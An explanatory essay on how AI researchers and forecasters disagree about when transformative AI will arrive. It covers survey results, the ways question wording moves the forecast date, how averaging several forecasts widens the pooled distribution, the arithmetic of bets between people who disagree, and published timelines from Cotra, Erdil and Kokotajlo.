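# How widely AI researchers disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and what this means for bets and joint work

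## Timeline estimates, their spread, and when two people gain from a bet

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. The milestone may be narrow, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, or it may be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. People who follow the field closely disagree widely about the dates, with estimates published in 2026 ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century.

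The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes AI forecasts, is near the early end of the range. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

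A much later estimate comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, where AGI means a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%. Timing may explain part of the gap between the two groups, since the panel answered in April and May, months before the evidence that most changed Lifland and colleagues' estimates.

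The gap matters to anyone who has to commit money or years of work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from a plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book started now would probably have its influence in time. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 should not start one. Much the same reasoning applies to a doctorate or a grant to found a new research field. Someone who trusts the early estimate will also find a bet on early arrival very cheap if it is priced on the late estimate.

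### A date with a long tail

A median and an 80% interval describe most of a timeline. The median is the year by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, and the 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That interval starts about nine years before the median and ends almost ninety years after it.

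Most published timelines have a long right tail. One reason is that the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but there is no limit on how late it can arrive. Uncertainty about the pace of progress adds to the skew. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at today's pace. Doubling the pace would shorten the wait by five years, while halving it would lengthen the wait by ten.

Progress could also stall. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes. Some forecasters adjust their estimates by hand, giving more probability to late dates, to allow for causes they have not thought of. One model gave fully automated coding a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly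 90% chance by January 2035. In August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

A lopsided probability curve is hard to summarize with a single year. Its peak, the most likely date, can come well before the median. Ord cites a curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, that peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median can also mislead people. Ord expects almost everyone who hears "4 years" to understand something like three to five years, when the forecaster may have meant a range from one year to more than twenty-five.

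### The milestone moves the date

Two people can agree completely about the technology and still give different years because they are forecasting different milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding, while other forecasters are predicting far more demanding milestones.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Wording from |
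|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues |
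| AGI, as the expert panel used the term | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Surveys of AI researchers, quoted by Forethought |
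| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Holden Karnofsky, cited by Sarma and colleagues |

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a definition with four conditions, and its users gave a 50% chance that AGI would meet them by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus definition easier to meet than many others. A Metaculus user who says 2033 and a panel member who says 2050 may therefore disagree by less than seventeen years.

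In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound much alike, so some of the 69-year difference probably reflects the wording of the questions.

Timeline estimates also depend on what "arrives" means. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the lag will be as long for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

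Forecasts can also rest on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Someone who expects a government to do so could accept their whole analysis and still predict a later year.

Researchers still disagree after all this is accounted for. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two people how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040, said around 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power could keep accelerating their own improvement for long.

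### Spread between people and within a person

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts is an example of spread between people, which is how far apart different forecasters' distributions are. Spread within a person is the width of one forecaster's own distribution. A chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows both for fifteen forecasters and forecasting groups. Each has a row with an icon at the median and a bar for the approximate confidence interval, so the scatter of the icons shows the spread between people and the length of a bar shows the spread within one.

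Disagreement between people can be large without each person being very uncertain, and vice versa. Ten people might all name 2040 while each thinks that date could be off by decades, or each might be nearly certain of a different year. With AI timelines, both disagreement and uncertainty are large, and the probability distributions of people with very different medians overlap a good deal.

One person's estimate can also move across much of the range in a few months. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly within a year. This is a large change in a headline estimate, but a wide earlier distribution would already have included 2030.

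### Averaging several timelines

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to hold a broad distribution. To keep a narrow one, a person has to assume that equally capable colleagues have little chance of seeing the matter more clearly. A simple way to take the colleagues into account is to average everyone's probabilities, date by date. Here are three invented forecasters, each with a long right tail:

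| Chance of arrival by | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Late | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Average of the three | 4% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 96% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the three above it. For 2030, that is (50 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 20. Early's 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2040, or 12 years. Middle's is 30 years wide and Late's is 60, so the average width is 34. The pooled distribution passes 10% around 2029 and, by linear interpolation between the last two columns, 90% around 2085, so its 80% interval is about 56 years wide. Pooling therefore gives an interval wider than the average individual one, but not necessarily wider than the widest, which here is Late's.

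Statisticians have an exact version of this. Variance measures width as the average squared distance from the mean, and Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, sets out the standard formula for an average of distributions:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + average squared distance of the individual means from the pooled mean

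The first term is the spread within people and the second is the spread between them. Take two forecasters with mean dates of 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, which is a variance of 100. Their pooled mean is 2045. Each mean lies 10 years from it, so the second term is also 100. The pooled variance is 200 and the pooled standard deviation about 14 years. (The formula needs a mean date, which nobody has who thinks the milestone may never arrive. Averaging date by date still works for such a person.)

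Knüppel and Krüger (2022), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, show that if individual forecasters judge their own variance without bias, the disagreement term worsens the pool's tendency to overstate uncertainty. They suggest removing the term. It is hard to know whether AI timelines call for the same correction, because that depends on how well these forecasters judge their own uncertainty, and there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check them against.

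If everyone averaged their timeline estimates with everyone else's, each person's distribution would widen to match the pool, and people would have no differences left to bet on.

### When both sides want the bet

Suppose A thinks an event will happen by a set date with probability p_A, and B gives it a lower probability, p_B. B offers A a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, at a price of 100q. A expects to gain 100p_A − 100q. B expects to gain 100q − 100p_B. Both amounts are positive exactly when

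p_B < q < p_A

Suppose p_A is 60%, p_B is 15% and q is 35%. A pays 35 for a ticket that A values at 60, so A expects to gain 25. B receives 35 for a promise that B expects to cost 15, so B expects to gain 20. We can check A's figure using the two possible outcomes. A sees a 60% chance of winning 65 and a 40% chance of losing 35, so A's expected gain is 39 − 14 = 25.

The two expected gains add up to 45 at any price, because their total is 100 times the difference between the two people's probabilities. The price only determines how the two people split that total. Here the break-even probability, at which neither side has an expected gain, is 35%.

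Whatever A wins, B loses, so both can expect a profit only because they disagree about the probability. If the true chance were 30%, A would lose 5 per ticket on average, even though A believed it was 60%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil meet the condition. On their stated probabilities, any price between 20 and 50 for a ticket on that event before 2029 should look good to both. At a price of 35, Erdil would expect to gain about 15 and Kokotajlo at least that much. A real contract would need a test for "more competent than any human expert" that both accepted in advance. The buyer might also worry that money may be worth little once such AI exists.

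Bets on distant events also tie up money, which Sarma and colleagues give as one reason prediction markets work poorly for such questions. Suppose the ticket above settles in ten years, and a referee holds A's 35 and B's 65 until then without interest. At 5% a year, A's money would otherwise have grown to 57, so an expected payout of 60 leaves A only 3 ahead. B's 65 would have grown to 106, but B expects only 85 back, so B should refuse the bet even though their probabilities differ by 45 percentage points.

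That pushes people towards bets that settle soon, but they may not disagree enough about the near term to gain from one. In the table of invented forecasters, Middle and Late have medians twenty years apart, yet they give arrival by 2028 probabilities of 2% and 0%. This leaves them an expected gain of only 2 per ticket to share, which hardly justifies the effort of arranging a bet. They disagree much more about arrival by 2040, to which they give 50% and 10%.

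The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public. The institute also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the medians were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively. A typical superforecaster and a typical member of the public were nine years apart on the first question but would have struggled to find a worthwhile bet on the second, though individuals within each group may have differed more.

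Two people who both estimate that transformative AI will arrive in 2040 can still make a bet now that both expect to gain from, if one is much less certain of the date. For example, the person with a narrow distribution might give arrival by 2028 a 1% chance, while the person with a wide one gives it 15%.

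## What large surveys show: the AI Impacts surveys and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Two projects have asked large groups of people the same timeline questions more than once. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts roughly every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The single year that people often quote from either project depends heavily on how the organizers phrased the question and who answered it.

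### The AI Impacts surveys

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts wrote to researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023 it added four more venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses. Of those contacted, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The rate was 17% in 2022, when 738 people took part, and somewhat above 15% in 2016. Before the main mailing in 2023, the organizers offered payment to about a thousand randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50.

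Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, which would bias the results if they expect different dates from those who did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, gives reasons to doubt a large bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. But women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84%. The Asian group expected HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that researchers who are optimistic about the field may have replied more often, which would instead make the survey's date too early.

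Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for such effects and found none big enough to change the results much. They worry more about forecasting skill, since their respondents know AI research well but are not forecasters.

Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within about 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 47. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve starts at zero today and has a long right tail, and two numbers set its shape and scale. In this example, the shape is 2 and the scale is 12 years. The fitted curve also gives a 71% chance within 30 years, although the respondent wasn't asked about 30 years.

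Grace and colleagues then averaged the probabilities from all respondents' fitted curves at each date, as in the table of invented forecasters above. They report the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which can differ from the median of respondents' individual 50% years. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Gap |
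|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample, so the addition of new venues does not explain the larger change.

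Forecasts for specific tasks moved far less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected date came forward by one year, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Respondents may have concluded that progress would speed up once AI could do most of these tasks. Or they may have had only a loose idea of when HLMI would arrive, which a year of exciting news could shift a long way.

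AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panelist, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

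### How the wording moves the date

The largest framing effect in these surveys comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the two framings produced dates 69 years apart. That year, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, which is about tasks, and 774 answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

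Taken literally, the forecasts for full automation and HLMI are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so none had to notice the conflict.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Before answering about full automation, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give a later date for the whole economy. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

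The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Using the same definition of HLMI, half the respondents named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The group that named years put the 50% point 17 years away, at about 2040, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the two groups' curves.

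The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. People may be reluctant to name a very distant year or to put a high probability on something so dramatic, and either habit would produce a gap in this direction. Someone who names 2040 when asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving might give a much lower figure when asked for the probability of HLMI by 2040. Anyone planning a bet with that person should ask both questions before agreeing on odds.

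### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and people who work on AI policy. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see how individuals change their minds and eventually score their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and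 the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

On average, the experts gave Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance, or a 35% chance in total that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. An impact that large is close to the definition of transformative AI.

Panellists in the same wave also forecast AGI, as defined in the table of milestones above. They first gave the probability that it would arrive before 2100, and then gave dates on the assumption that it would. The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, on that assumption, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

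To get the overall chance of AGI by each year, we multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, the median expert's unconditional median is about 2057, seven years later than the institute's headline date. The same calculation gives superforecasters a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the published one.

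The overall figure for AGI by 2039 is 20%, below the 35% chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture by 2040. Part of the difference may be statistical, since the impact figure is an average across experts and the AGI figure comes from medians. But many panellists may also expect AI to transform society before it can outperform strong professionals in every occupation.

The date of 2057 is rough because the 80% and the conditional dates are medians of separate questions. The person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Here are three invented panellists:

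| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Cal | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the true median of the last column is 24%. Multiplying medians is exact if ranking panellists by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That seems roughly plausible for a real panel, so the result is probably not far off. Calculating the exact median would require both figures from each panellist.

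### Predicting what the panel will say

In November 2025 a writer named Yarrow Bouchard pointed out a problem with another of the panel's questions in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But it had asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

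A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Bouchard draws a comparison with an election forecast that gives Joe Biden 55% of the vote. Biden's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, and we can't tell which from the vote share alone.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the arithmetic. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will choose "rapid" by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

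0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

This is 36%, much higher than the expert's real belief. For the question the institute actually asked, about the share of panellists, titotal gets a best answer of 35%. The same calculation in reverse implies that an expert who held the same view of the panel and gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" verdict would put the probability of rapid progress at only about 4%.

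Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. The answers are therefore probably a mix of ordinary probabilities and predicted shares, with no way to tell which are which.

The institute accepted the point about its wording, and by early December it had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself on the grounds that it can count the panel's votes, and so score the forecasts and reward accuracy, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that forecasting other people's verdicts is useful when a panellist is too stubborn to change their own.

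Titotal agreed that some questions need to be scorable but wanted a direct question alongside them. Without one, someone who expects rapid progress and trusts the panel could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. Asking both questions would solve this problem with little extra effort.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard gave such capabilities less than a one in a thousand chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The measurements described below strongly support their view on software, but do not cover household robots.

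The AGI question also depends on the panel's verdict. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute asked for a probability, so panellists had no reason to confuse it with a vote share, but their answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The distortion is small for someone who trusts the panel. If a panellist thinks the majority has a 95% chance of being right whether or not AGI exists, an answer of 80% implies that they see about an 83% chance of AGI before 2100.

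The dates could be more misleading, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and checking all of them could take years. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 but not a majority verdict until 2050 should answer 2050.

### The panel's forecasts against METR's measurements

The panel has also forecast results that arrive within months, so these forecasts can be checked long before any forecast for 2050. Several of them concern the time horizons that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures on software tasks. METR records how long skilled people take on each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in this human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

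The panel's median forecasts of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 ranged from 3 hours (the public) to 3.5 hours (superforecasters). The record was 1.5 hours when the April survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts. Todd had predicted 6 hours and judged in October that this was on track.

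METR's latest figure is much higher, but it isn't directly comparable with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is eight times the forecast, but the forecast is for an 80% horizon, and the difference in success rates could account for most of the gap. The best 50% horizon in March, about 12 hours, was also eight times the best 80% horizon in April, which was 1.5 hours.

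The measurements are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the March figure. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A bet on a time horizon should therefore specify which version of the task set will be used to settle it.

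The panel's longer forecasts look more clearly wrong. Superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 and experts in 2030, but going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes only about 1.4 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace they would reach eight hours five months from May 2026. Even at half that pace, they would reach it around March 2027.

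Other short-range forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five correct answers out of 15, so luck could have played a part. But Todd found that several kinds of forecast were too low. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

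These misses are a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI date is too late, but it is hard to say by how much. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted little effect on GDP and employment so far. The definition of AGI also covers many jobs whose output can't be checked automatically, and models are weaker at those. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A panellist could have badly underestimated progress in programming and still be roughly right about AGI if the last occupations AI masters depend mostly on judgement.

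### How much of the spread is real disagreement

Some of the spread in published dates comes from who answers, though profession seems to matter less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts' and superforecasters' conditional medians for AGI are also only three years apart.

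The differences are much larger between groups that people join partly because of their views on AI. Participants in AI Digest's forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the median from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, although they also answered later. Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* that October. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

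The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mostly on how fast it will improve. Staff may know about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to work at Anthropic. The percentages are shares of people, so they cannot be used as probabilities. Someone who thinks the discovery is 55% likely and someone who is certain of it both count towards the 91%.

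The wording of a question can change the forecast date more than most differences between groups do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later, and asking for probabilities instead of years made it 17 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so systematic differences between respondents can't explain either gap. Leaving out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century makes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's date about seven years earlier.

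Researchers who answer the same survey still disagree widely. When we combine the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that range comes from mixing the two questions. The panel gives a cleaner example because everyone answered the same question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

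Writing down the terms of a bet removes differences in wording, but not this kind of disagreement. At a price of 55, one of those groups would have wanted to buy a ticket that paid 100 if AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the other would have wanted to sell it. The solution announced in September 2026 would favour the buyers, but they could wait several years for their money if the terms required formal validation of the proof.

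## Forecasters who publish full distributions: Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo, 2023 to 2026

Most people in the surveys above gave a few numbers and no reasons, but a handful of forecasters have published their full distributions, explained them at length and later revised them. The fullest record starts in November 2023 with *AI Timelines*, in which Habryka brought together three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. They were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research; Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch; and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

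Each drew a curve for the date when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The milestone concerns what AI could do, so it can arrive years before employers replace anyone. Later in the discussion, all three also gave a probability of AGI by 2027, without settling on an exact definition of AGI.

| Forecaster | Median wait for the remote-job milestone | Median year | Chance of AGI by 2027 |
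|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | 50% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | 20% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | 6% |

Cotra expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo, and Erdil about three times as long as Cotra. Their distributions still overlap a good deal. Ord, who overlaid them for Forethought, points out that they have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. Cotra gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's median scenario or something faster, and 15% to Erdil's or something slower, leaving 60% for scenarios in between.

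She also said that it is hard to argue about 25% versus 50%, because so little evidence separates them. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 50% is 1 to 1, so a single observation three times as likely if Kokotajlo's scenario was true as if it was false would have moved her to his number.

Erdil's long tail came largely from doubt about the method Cotra and Kokotajlo used. Both modeled how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it, and counted better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think such a model had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

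Erdil could think Cotra's approach is as likely to be right as wrong and still have a median of 40 years, three times as far away as Cotra's. Suppose Cotra's curve reaches 80% after 40 years and Erdil's alternative curve reaches only 20%. Giving each curve half the weight yields 40% + 10% = 50%.

### Long tasks, products and automated research

One disagreement was about how much training on long tasks AI would need. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in less than a second, while someone running a company may wait months. If AI needs a lot of training on slow tasks, that training will take an enormous amount of computation. Kokotajlo expected a small amount of it to be enough. He suggested 100 trillion short predictions plus 100 million or fewer tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

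By 2023 Cotra mostly agreed, but she still worried that models learned unfamiliar things poorly. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, and she did not expect AI to generalize that far soon. She thought developers could work around this by training AI directly on programming and AI research, which would make it very good at those tasks but awkward at others. Erdil thought these weaknesses would keep AI out of much of the economy.

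Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026. The three said what probability they would give AGI by 2027 at each step:

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: its developer trains it as a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
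| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions of people treat AI as a co-worker, and it roughly doubles the productivity of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's figures rise fairly evenly, while Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at the last step. He reasoned that an AI doing practically all the work of an AI laboratory would already be AGI. He said he might hardly change his estimate if it could automate the research but not the company's other work. Cotra and Kokotajlo thought AI would most likely develop in this lopsided way. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that AI had roughly reached the co-worker stage, a few months behind his schedule.

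The same comments record a test that Kokotajlo and Erdil devised over dinner. Kokotajlo, who does not write code, expected that within four years AI assistants would replace the engineers he would otherwise need for most of his experiments. According to Kokotajlo, Erdil thought this unlikely within 15 years. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within the four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. The four years end around the end of 2027. The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 suggests that Kokotajlo will win.

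Good test results do not always lead to useful products, and all three had to adjust for this. The AI products of 2023 were about what Cotra had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he had also been too optimistic, because he had assumed that at least one laboratory would always take the fastest route to AGI. But he thought this mistake had put his forecast off by only a few years, because laboratories can use rough tools internally long before customers would want them.

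Erdil and Cotra preferred to allow for delays by multiplying the expected wait, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend in chip performance to allow for surprises. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, then two years away, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. He thought adding another 15 years was very implausible.

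By early 2025 Cotra had evidence for both shorter and longer timelines. Around the time of the dialogue she had started funding tests built from tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tests in two to three years, but it was on course to do so in one to one and a half. Yet she still had almost no use for AI agents herself, and the assistant she had expected to book her flights had not appeared. She wrote under Habryka's dialogue that if it had, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

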